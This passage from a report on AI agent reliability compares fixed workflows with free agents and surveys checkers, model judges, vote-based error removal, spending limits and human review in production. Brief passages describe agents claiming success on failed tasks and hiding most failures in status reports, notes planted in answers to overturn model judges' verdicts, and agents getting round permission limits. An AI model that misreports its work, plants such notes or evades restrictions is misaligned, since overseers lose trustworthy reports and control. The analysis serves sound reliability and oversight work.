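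They also report that the 384 accepted workflows are 100% reliable. This is largely because the last check discards any workflow that gives a wrong answer on the test cases. The figure doesn't measure how the accepted code would handle a request unlike those cases.

Removing the model completely works only when the input is regular. On 5,680 scanned invoices, code that searched for text patterns correctly extracted only 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number and the total. A fixed workflow that called a model to read each field and used code for everything else reached 80.0%. A single direct model call also reached 80.0%, and two popular agent frameworks reached 80.0% and 77.8%. All four designs that used a model misread at least one key field in five, so fixing the steps made almost no difference to the main source of error. Fixing the steps helped more with the individual lines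 of an invoice, where the fixed workflow scored 80.4% and the others 74.5% to 78.9%.

On some tasks, though, generated code does far better than a model. Kumar and colleagues had a model write a workflow for planning trips between several cities. Their handwritten pipeline solved 21% of these tasks and the agent 16%. The generated program solved 97% without calling a model, by extracting the requirements with text patterns and then searching for a route that met them. This worked because the requests had a regular form, which customer emails seldom have.

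### Agent runs turned into fixed playbooks

A company may not know the right steps in advance. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that lets agents discover the steps and gradually turns those steps into code. The system handles tens of thousands of faults a month in a cloud network.

An agent investigates each new kind of fault but needs a person's approval before it changes anything. When it succeeds, software turns its sequence of tool calls into a playbook. Once the playbook has at least ten successful runs, and at least 90% of them followed the same sequence, it can become a hybrid, in which the steps are fixed and a model only interprets or classifies. Code can replace the model completely after at least 50 successful hybrid runs, further tests, and a human review of the logic.

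Over eight months, the share of faults handled entirely by code rose from zero to about 45%. By the end, hybrids handled about 30% and agents the remaining 25%. The agent cost per fault fell by more than 70% while the number of faults roughly doubled.

The system can also return a fixed playbook to its hybrid form. It did so after an update to some network equipment changed the format of a command's output and the playbook could no longer read it. In the hybrid form, a model could interpret the new format, and the system restored the fixed version after a series of successful runs. This worked because the playbook failed visibly. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the playbook might have kept running with the wrong numbers.

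Malik says fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, but doesn't give separate failure rates for agents, hybrids and fixed playbooks. Comparing them would be difficult anyway, because the faults that become playbooks are the common ones that agents already solve the same way each time. The promotion thresholds are also low, since ten successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 50 with a rate of up to 6%. The human review and the option of going back to a model are therefore very important.

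### The same tasks under three designs

Most of these results come from people testing their own designs on tasks that suit fixed steps. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026), which tests another such system on ten workflows its authors wrote, acknowledges that this may bias the results. The comparisons can also go out of date quickly. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Agentless, a 2024 system that repaired software in three fixed stages, more effectively than agents that planned for themselves. That result is weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026.

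In a more even test, *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three setups on 52 engineering tasks. Each task was to design a tiny structure that controls light in a particular way. In the fixed workflow, the model proposed a design in a set format, and code checked it, simulated it and returned the results. A structured agent used the same simulation tool but chose its own steps. A coding agent chose its own steps and also wrote its own simulation code.

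Five models attempted every task once with each design, with at most five rounds of revision and one hour per task. The fixed workflow failed in 100 of 260 runs (38.5%), the structured agent in 133 (51.2%) and the coding agent in 115 (44.2%). The order was different for the stronger models:

| Model (52 runs per design) | Fixed workflow failed | Structured agent failed | Coding agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
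| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.4% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.3% | 48.1% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.6% | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.9% | 28.8% | 17.3% |

The fixed workflow's lead over the coding agent comes entirely from the two Gemini 2.5 models. Without those models, the fixed workflow failed in 34.6% of 156 runs and the coding agent in 30.1%. With Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent failed on nine tasks and the fixed workflow on 14. That difference could be chance, since each task was run only once, but the trend fits the idea that stronger models make better use of the freedom to plan their own steps.

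The designs also failed in different ways. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues gave each failed run one main cause, shown here as a share of all 260 runs:

| Main cause of failure | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time or left the evaluation incomplete | 11.2% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Error in code or in using a tool | 0% | 0% | 11.2% |
| Faulty or misplaced file | 0% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
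| Simulator error | 13.1% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Missing or invalid result | 1.5% | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Wrong simulation settings | 3.5% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Design missed its target | 9.2% | 7.3% | 2.3% |

The fixed workflow had no failures from code or misplaced files, because the model didn't handle either. Simulator breakdowns and finished designs that didn't perform well enough were more common causes of failure for it than for the coding agent. Errors with code and files caused 50 of the coding agent's 115 failures, but it rarely delivered a design that missed the target. If better software skills removed those 50 failures and nothing else went wrong in those runs, its failure rate would drop to 25%.

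The structured agent's results suggest that freedom to choose the steps helps little by itself. The agent had the same simulation tool as the fixed workflow but did much worse with the older models, often because it lost track of its results or settings. With the newer models, it did about as well. It also used far more tokens than the fixed workflow. With Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 1.5 million per run, compared with 314,000 for the fixed workflow and 1.37 million for the coding agent.

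The grading adds some uncertainty because the model that produced the designs also wrote the script used to grade them. A weak model may therefore have graded its own work badly. All three designs were graded this way, but the effect may not have been equal.

### Where the free agent wins

The clearest win for an agent comes from customer conversations. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a complete flowchart in its instructions and let it manage the conversation. In the other condition, the same model worked under LangGraph, a popular framework for fixing steps in code. The code kept track of the current box in the flowchart and gave the model instructions for that box alone. At each fork, an extra model call chose the branch. Each condition had 200 simulated conversations per subject:

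| Subject | Boxes in flowchart | Agent failed | Steps in code failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Support for the video-call service Zoom | 14 | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5.0% | 17.0% |

Altogether, the agent failed in 34 of 600 conversations (5.7%) and the coded version in 100 (16.7%). Many of the coded version's failures began at the forks in the flowchart. If the model chose the wrong type of insurance claim at the start, the code asked the wrong questions from then on. In travel booking, the coded version sometimes ended the conversation too early or went back to questions that the customer had already answered. The agent could recover because every call included the full flowchart, but this also made it cost 30% to 40% more.

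A pipeline with coded branches can still go wrong if a model chooses which branch to take. The narrow instructions made that choice harder because the model handled each step without seeing the rest of the procedure. Passing more of the conversation and the policy to each step might avoid some of these failures.

A conversation counted as a failure here if it scored 3 or less out of 5 for completing the procedure, and Claude Sonnet was both the agent and the judge. When GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations, it also rated the agent clearly higher for completing the procedure, accuracy and consistency, but gave almost equal scores for how natural the conversations sounded.

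In the companion study, Dennis, Patil and colleagues ran a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, under a different program that also tracked the flowchart in code. This version failed in only 4.5% of 200 travel conversations, compared with 24.0% for Sonnet 4.5 under LangGraph. It wasn't better overall, because its average score for completing the procedure was slightly lower. But since both programs used fixed steps, the high failure rate under LangGraph must come partly from that program or from how Sonnet 4.5 worked with it.

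In the same study, researchers also trained small models on thousands of example conversations to follow a procedure without a flowchart or code to direct them. The models failed in 5.5% of travel conversations, 11.0% of Zoom conversations and 9.0% of insurance conversations. A travel conversation cost about $0.001, compared with $0.077 under LangGraph. However, any change to the procedure requires retraining, which takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight powerful chips or three to four hours on one.

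None of these conversations used tools, so no version could issue a wrong refund or change a record. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues accept that code may still be useful when an agent works with databases and other outside systems. In the kettle example, their results support letting an agent talk to the customer and find out what went wrong, but not letting it decide whether to apply the 30-day limit before paying the refund.

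## How well can automatic checks replace a human reviewer?

A shop that no longer has an employee approving refunds can instead use a checker, a program or model that accepts or rejects the output of a step or a whole run. If the checker rejects the output, the workflow tries again. How much this helps depends on how many errors the checker catches and whether another attempt is likely to go better.

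### Checking and retrying

Suppose a step succeeds with probability p, and the checker catches a share d of errors without ever rejecting correct output. An attempt can be right and accepted, with probability p, or wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Otherwise the checker rejects it and the workflow retries. The output that finally gets through is therefore right with probability

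P(right) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If p is 95% and d is 90%, this comes to 99.5%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 95%. This adds little work, since the checker rejects only 4.5% of attempts.

| Share of errors caught | Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 77% | 7% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

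False alarms mostly waste time. If the checker also rejects a fifth of correct outputs, the success rate of a ten-step workflow falls only to 94%, but each step takes an average of 1.31 attempts instead of 1.05.

Repeated mistakes do more harm. The formula gives every retry a 95% chance of success, but a model that misreads a clause may misread it again. Suppose half of the errors come from cases the model always gets wrong. With unlimited retries, the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer in each of these cases, and ten-step success is 76% instead of 95%. If the workflow stops after three attempts, 73% of these cases end in three rejections, so the failure is at least visible.

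The checker may also make the same mistakes as the model. If the model takes "I've gone back to using my old kettle" as a sign that the new one is faulty, a second copy of the model will probably agree. If half of all errors are misreadings like this, a checker that catches 90% of random slips but no misreadings catches only 45% of errors. A ten-step workflow would then succeed 75% of the time.

### Voting over a million steps

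A workflow can ask for the same answer several times and take a vote instead of checking it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used the small model GPT-4.1 mini and made every move correctly.

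Each model call receives the solving strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns a single move and the resulting position. The software discards any answer that breaks the required format or runs past 750 tokens, because such answers often come from faulty reasoning. It keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other.

To see how well this works, suppose each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and otherwise to a single wrong answer. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror image, with all the votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the probabilities of the two sequences are in the ratio p^k to (1 − p)^k. This gives

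P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that errs once in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle if a single vote decides each move. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as MAKER did, raises it to 99.9%. Longer jobs need only slightly larger leads, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

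The formula assumes that errors in different votes are independent. This was nearly true here, since in two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But one move in the full run took 18 votes because the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one in some of its answers. If it had made that mistake in most of its answers on any step, the run would no longer have been perfect.

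Voting only works for steps with one right answer in a fixed form, because the software counts only exact matches. The reason for a refund qualifies, since it must be "faulty" or "unwanted". An email to the customer doesn't, because two good drafts would count as different answers. The right answer also has to be the most likely one. If the model picks the right label only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts its accuracy to 23%. The vote also has to come before the action, since the shop can ask for the label five times but should pay the refund only once.

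Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy for the puzzle, which they acknowledge ordinary code can solve. Their result shows that voting can remove random errors from a long, well-defined procedure, but it provides little evidence about jobs in which the model has to work out what to do.

### Rules, tests and proofs

Rules written in ordinary code are the most reliable checks for the errors they cover. The shop's code can refuse any refund that exceeds the price paid, comes after 30 days or repeats an earlier one. If the records are right, these rules catch every refund that breaks them and raise no false alarms. However, a $60 refund to a customer who changed their mind passes all three.

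Automatic checks therefore often have low measured catch rates, even when their rules work perfectly. For instance, PlanCompiler's checks stopped only 41% of its failures, and thousands of automatic tests missed most of the silent failures in Wu's personal assistant.

A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. Software can check the proof. A shop could prove, for example, that its payment code never refunds the same item twice. But a proof can't show that the customer's kettle leaks, or that the specification matches what the shop intended. Proofs are therefore better suited to checking the code around the model than the model's interpretation of a message.

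### How accurate are model judges?

A second model can check things that are hard to write as rules, but its error rates can be high. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked three models to judge software repairs by 35 coding agents on 250 issues. The judges saw the issue and the repair, and the project's own tests supplied the correct verdict. The last column applies the retry formula, with false alarms included, to an agent that succeeds 60% of the time:

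| Judge | Failed repairs accepted (median) | Good repairs rejected (median) | Accepted repairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 66% |

Even with the strictest judge, about a quarter of accepted repairs would be wrong, and that assumes retries don't repeat the same mistake. The judges couldn't run the code, so a judge with access to tools might do better. Some repairs that failed the tests may have been correct, because the tests contain errors.

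On the same issues, the judges accepted failed repairs from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A company that tests its judge on one agent and then upgrades the agent may therefore overestimate how many errors the judge still catches. In one comparison, an upgrade to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered the test-based success rate by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's judgments showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6.

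AI judges did no better with customer service. Advani tested whether five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, could tell false claims of success from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to classify conversations with confident closing messages as successes. A simple classifier trained on the words in those messages scored 0.83 on new tasks, but below 0.7 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

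Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the two methods were tested on different mixes of cases. The reported precision figures imply that almost half of the judge's test cases were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of cases would therefore have caught little more than a fifth of the false successes.

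What a judge sees can matter more than which model it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because the text it read was the same. When told to check every step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Planted faults in a scripted setting are probably easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, since Advani's judges also read whole conversations and did no better when told to go through them turn by turn.

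A judge's verdict must also be able to stop the run. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, but the automatic gate stopped nothing. In a set of 220 conversations, though, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. Its scoring form had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming the order, and the judge filed this under brand voice too. The gate didn't use the scores anyway and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

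People can also write messages to the model that acts as judge. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, inserted a note for the judge into the worse of two answers. The note overturned 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts, but up to 49% of those from 14 cheaper models built for quick decisions. A customer who knows that a model checks refunds could add a similar note to a refund request.

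The agent's own review is the cheapest check and probably the weakest. In Advani's AppWorld data, older agents disclosed only about a quarter of their failures in their status reports. At that rate, retries would raise the success rate in the ten-step example from 60% to just 68%.

### Agents that check other agents

Companies sometimes split a job between several agents, partly so that one can catch another's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It first covered 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and now covers 260. Every arrangement had the same tools and token budget.

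| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues derived from the text the agents produced. It doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, compared with 53.7% for agents with a coordinator and 53.4% for one agent alone. Independent agents do worst because the software joins their answers together without comparing them or holding the kind of vote that made MAKER reliable.

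A coordinator checks the other agents' work before combining it, but on average this only brought the team back to the level of a single agent. Results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where agents can study filings and news separately, success rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator. In a Minecraft crafting task, where each move depends on the last, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%.

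Teams of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models succeed well over 45% of the time on many office tasks. On WorkBench, for example, the coordinator made almost no difference even with the models in the study (62.1% against 62.9%).

### Limiting the damage

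Since every checker misses some errors, engineers also design workflows to limit the harm from errors. One method is to save a checkpoint, a record of the run's state, after each step. If the refund pipeline crashes while writing the email, it can resume there instead of starting again and paying the refund twice. Checkpoints also reduce repeated work. In a job of 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of a visible failure, starting over after every failure takes 173 steps on average, while resuming from the last checkpoint takes 101. Checkpoints don't help with silent errors, because the workflow saves a wrong amount just as it would a correct one, so any check should run before the save.

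Some actions also need to be safe to repeat. If the payment service times out, the refund may or may not have gone through, so trying again could pay the customer twice. The usual solution is to attach a unique key to each refund, such as the order number plus the item. When the service receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result and pays nothing more. Code should create the key, because a model might write a new one for each attempt.

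Spending limits cap the loss even when every check fails. If the payment code allows at most $100 per refund and $2,000 per day, the agent can't lose more than $2,000 in a day. The Optimistic Iconoclast's *The 12.5% Reality*, a newsletter essay by the co-founder of an agent startup, suggests a similar limit, letting an agent decide refunds only on transactions below 500 Brazilian reais, with a weekly human audit. Limits are less useful against small, repeated errors. An agent that overpays 200 customers by $9 each loses $1,800 without exceeding the limit on any single refund.

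A workflow can also make its changes reversible. It can mark a record as cancelled instead of deleting it, or hold payments and emails for an hour before sending them. The delay helps only if a person or an automatic check detects the error within that hour.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

The remaining option is to send uncertain cases to an employee, which brings back some of the human oversight that the company wanted to remove. Advani's classifier gives an idea of the workload. Take 1,000 finished cases that the agent presents as done, of which about 70 are false successes, as in Advani's data. Suppose an employee needs five minutes per case and spots every error:

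| Cases flagged | False successes found | False successes missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 | 4 hours |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 8 hours |
| 200 | 62 | 8 | 17 hours |
| All 1,000 | 70 | 0 | 83 hours |

Reviewing 100 flagged cases removes most of the errors for about a tenth of the work of a full review. Doubling the review time finds only 12 more errors. The agent would also openly fail or hand over about 86 other cases, which adds seven hours of work if each takes five minutes. A shop with 1,000 cases a day would therefore need about two full-time employees, and 20 wrong cases a day would go undetected.

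A stronger model could review the doubtful cases first. Subramanian had cheap models choose the better of two answers and send the cases they were unsure about to Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of instruction-following, sending 17% of cases to Opus matched the accuracy of using it for everything (91.7%). On harder questions about factual and logical correctness, sending 60% gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. This saves money but doesn't remove Opus's own errors, and choosing between two answers is a different task from deciding whether a single run succeeded.

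Like some of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied, the shop would also have to sample the unflagged cases. If 20 of those 900 cases were false successes, an employee would have to read 45 at random, on average, to find one, which would take almost four more hours.

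## How do agents in production differ from demonstrations?

A company deciding how much human review to keep may have seen the agent only in a demonstration. In production, customers or staff use the agent for real work. Their requests are more varied than a presenter's, the records are messier, and the company can't discard a bad run. Companies that have put agents into production have mostly kept people involved and limited what the agents can do.

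### Why demonstrations mislead

A single successful run is very weak evidence of reliability. By the formula for tests without a failure, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and five successes in a row with a rate of up to 45%. These limits hold only if the runs are a fair sample of the work and the audience sees all of them.

Presenters usually choose requests they know the agent can handle. Claude Opus 5 failed a third of its Thinkingbox runs overall, but a presenter could show it succeeding repeatedly by choosing only from the 241 tasks it completed every time. Suman Debnath, of the AI infrastructure company Crusoe, gives a simpler example in an interview with Chaney (2026), *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*. In a demonstration, the user asks for a meeting at 3 p.m., while a real user asks for one next week but not on Tuesday, so the agent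 also has to work out time zones and compare several calendars.

A recorded demonstration may also be the best of several runs. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Viewers would see only the successful run, even though the agent would fail for four in ten customers.

Demonstration data tends to be clean. In a demonstration of the kettle example, the customer would have one account and one order, and would give the order number in the first message. A real customer might have two accounts and an order from before the shop changed its software, and might not know the order number. Missing information alone can cause many failures, as Zhao and colleagues found with long payment tasks.

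People may also correct for an agent's mistakes without recording that they did. A presenter rewords a request that went badly in rehearsal, and employees in a pilot fix a wrong amount because that is their job. These corrections make the agent look more reliable than it is until the company removes the employees who make them.

### What deployed agents looked like in 2025

The most detailed study of agents in real use is *Measuring Agents in Production*, which Pan and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Fourteen of the 20 teams had a system in full production, and the other six were in the last stage of a pilot. The main survey results cover 86 systems that respondents described as in production or in a pilot. All questions were optional, so the number of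 answers varies:

| Survey result | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly serves people, as opposed to other software | 92.5% | 67 |
| Can take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 |
| Runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Runs fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| Team uses human evaluation | 74% | 31 |
| Team uses a model as a judge | 52% | 31 |
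| Team uses rule-based checks | 42% | 31 |

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows in which developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance, though in some of them the model could choose its own actions within a task. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent moved code to a new version of the data-processing software Spark and worked in a sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from the live one.

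The teams limited their agents to keep them controllable. Short runs also give errors less chance to compound. By comparison, the payment tasks in BizAgentBench need an average of 112 tool calls. If a step is roughly one tool call, most of the systems in the survey never ran for anywhere near that many steps without a break.

Neither the survey's finding about human users nor its 74% figure for human evaluation shows that people closely supervised the systems. Pan and colleagues say that serving human users allows direct oversight, but 40% of the systems mainly served customers outside the company. A customer who gets an email about a $60 refund can't look in the shop's database to see whether the right order changed. Human evaluation includes tests during development as well as checks on live output, and respondents could select several evaluation methods, so the 74% figure doesn't mean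 that people checked every run.

Output is easier to review when a system doesn't have to respond immediately. Fifteen of the 20 teams had systems that didn't need to answer in real time, and at seven of those teams, people reviewed the output at their own pace. Some teams processed requests in hourly or nightly batches. Teams told Pan and colleagues that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the job to a coworker, so a short wait for approval would use up little of the time saved.

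### How teams keep errors from doing harm

The interviewed teams achieved acceptable reliability mainly by restricting what a mistake could affect. Six let their agents read records but not change them. One of these agents diagnoses faults in a company's online services. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and engineers decide whether to carry out the plan.

Three teams used sandboxes. The code-migration agent, for example, makes and tests its changes in a copy of the system. Software has to verify the result before the changes reach the live version. Another team wrote its own narrow set of tools around its production systems, which hid the internal functions from the agent. One team gave each agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that agents could get around the restrictions when a tool and a document had conflicting permissions.

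Experts often have to approve an agent's important actions. Agents that serve outside customers tend to have the tightest limits, such as a fixed sequence of actions, access only to chosen documents, and required human approval at critical steps. Many teams released their agents to employees first, because mistakes inside the company do less damage and a colleague can step in.

None of these measures makes the model more accurate. If the fault-finding agent names the wrong cause, the engineer loses a few minutes, but the service keeps running. A read-only agent's good record is therefore poor evidence that a refund agent will be reliable, because a refund agent has to change records and move money.

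Most teams also lacked a way to measure how often their agents failed. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. It can take a long time to find out whether an agent's answer was correct. The team whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approvals learns of some errors only when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money.

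One team ran old models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a workflow built around the old model's behavior. A supervised agent that works well may therefore depend on a particular model as well as on particular people.

### What the study can't establish

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better models. Their evidence shows that successful teams restrict their agents, but it doesn't show that the restrictions caused the success, because the study includes only systems that reached a pilot or production. Teams that gave up may have used the same restrictions. The study also reports no failure rates, so readers can't use it to compare the reliability of restricted and freer agents.

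The finding that reliability is the biggest challenge is based on 29 answers. Eleven of those respondents (about 38%) ranked "core technical performance" first. That category also includes speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users, so fewer than 11 may have had reliability in mind.

The sample is small and self-selected. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, events for agent developers and an online course, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for the 68% figure and about 15 for the 74% figure. The survey probably also missed many small automations that people build for themselves, such as those based on n8n templates. The templates that Tang and colleagues examined rarely included human approval.

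The results are also more than a year old. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. METR's time horizons have grown much longer since then, so a limit of ten steps may no longer be typical. Pan and colleagues expect the general principles to last. They describe their figures as qualitative evidence, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

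### How much runs unattended now

Newer evidence is patchy, and much of it concerns software development. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat on whether companies let agents change live software or systems after automatic checks, without human approval. Among respondents whose companies use autonomous agents, the share who said their company allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

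Fewer companies allow unreviewed changes than these figures suggest. In August, 32% of the companies with autonomous agents did so, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards it, while 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

A 19-point fall in a month would be a remarkable change of policy, and some of the apparent loss of trust may come from differences between the two groups surveyed. The surveys questioned separate groups of volunteers, and August's had only 140 people. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, which is hard to believe as a real change. The groups probably differed in ways other than their mix of job roles, which doesn't explain the fall because trust also dropped among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%.

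AI writes most of Google's new code, but people are still involved. The Decoder reported that the AI-written share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and later to 75%, and that human developers review this code. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, according to Decrypt. At most about 12% of changes were therefore completed without such help, and developers may have reviewed those too.

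Outside software, agents were still fairly rare in late 2025. Lenovo commissioned the research firm IDC to survey 3,120 business and technology managers in September and October. Only 21% reported significant use of agents, and 60% said their organisation was more than a year from being ready to use them widely. The results didn't show how many of those agents worked without review.

None of these sources gives the share of agent runs that take effect without human review. One company may allow unreviewed changes only in a minor tool, while another may have a single workflow that accounts for millions of unreviewed runs.

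### Removing review in stages

A company can move gradually from approving every action an agent takes to approving none. Debnath describes a progression that starts with shadow mode, in which the agent observes while employees do the work. The agent then assists them, later acts with limited independence under supervision, and finally acts alone. If the agent in shadow mode also records what it would have done, the company can compare its decisions with those of employees who haven't seen them, without putting customers at risk.

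Utah's trial of AI prescribing by the company Legion sets a required agreement rate for each stage. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. An AI that only just passes could have a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6% after the first stage and 1.6% after the second, at 95% confidence. The evidence improves as physicians review less, but it is still far too weak to rule out rare errors. Even 1,000 prescriptions without a disagreement would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%.

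A physician may also agree with the AI when it is wrong, either by approving its proposal too quickly or by making the same mistake. The final stage, in which physicians read only a random monthly sample, can miss changes as well. If they read 50 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, they would have only a 39% chance of seeing an error that month. A company using this approach would need to return to an earlier stage whenever the model changed, because the earlier reviews tested the old version.

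Some actions can move through the stages faster than others. Debnath considers a task suitable for autonomy if the result is easy to undo, the agent has all the information it needs, and the inputs are predictable. By this standard, the shop could let the agent draft replies long before letting it pay refunds. Debnath also recommends bringing a person back for expensive actions, sensitive records and cases where the agent has low confidence. Low confidence is the weakest of these triggers, because agents' confidence ratings did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones in the Princeton study.

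### Where the popular failure rates come from

Articles about agents often say that 95% of AI pilots fail, that companies will cancel 40% of agent projects, or that 88% of projects never reach production. None of these figures measures how often an agent fails at a task.

The 95% figure comes from *State of AI in Business 2025*, a report from NANDA. NANDA grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technology for connecting agents. Raynovich (2025) points out in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the report gives the figure in one sentence without explaining its origin. The report draws on 52 interviews and other data, but discloses little about who took part or how NANDA collected the data.

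Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor whom Raynovich quotes, found only one related number in the report, a 5% rate of successful implementation for custom business AI tools. The report defines success as "causing a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". A tool that did its job correctly every day but didn't noticeably change productivity or profits would count among the other 95%.

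Raynovich also couldn't tell from the report whether the 5% is a share of all companies or only of those that ran pilots. NANDA's chart indicates that about 20% of companies had piloted such tools, so if the 5% is a share of all companies, the failure rate for pilots was 75%. Raynovich's firm has collected more than 130 published examples of companies that benefited from AI, but Raynovich accepts that the firm looked for successes, so the examples can't be used to calculate a better rate.

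The 40% figure is a forecast from June 2025, when Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner also cited a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but they reported how much their organisations had invested in agents, not whether the agents worked. It added that many sellers relabel ordinary chatbots and automation software as agents, so some of the cancelled projects may not involve agents. Even Pan and colleagues cite a news report of this forecast among studies showing that deployments often fail or underdeliver.

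The 88% figure comes from an earlier survey that IDC conducted for Lenovo. SoftwareSeni's *Why 88 to 95 Percent of Enterprise AI Pilots Never Reach Production* traces it to the finding that for every 33 proofs of concept a company starts, four reach production. A proof of concept is a small trial to test whether an idea is workable. Four out of 33 is 12%, the number a Lenovo manager discusses in CIO&Leader's *88% of AI projects never leave the lab*. The survey covered AI of all kinds. In its Asia-Pacific results, IDC's *CIO Playbook 2025* (2025) names poor data as the main reason projects fell short of expectations.

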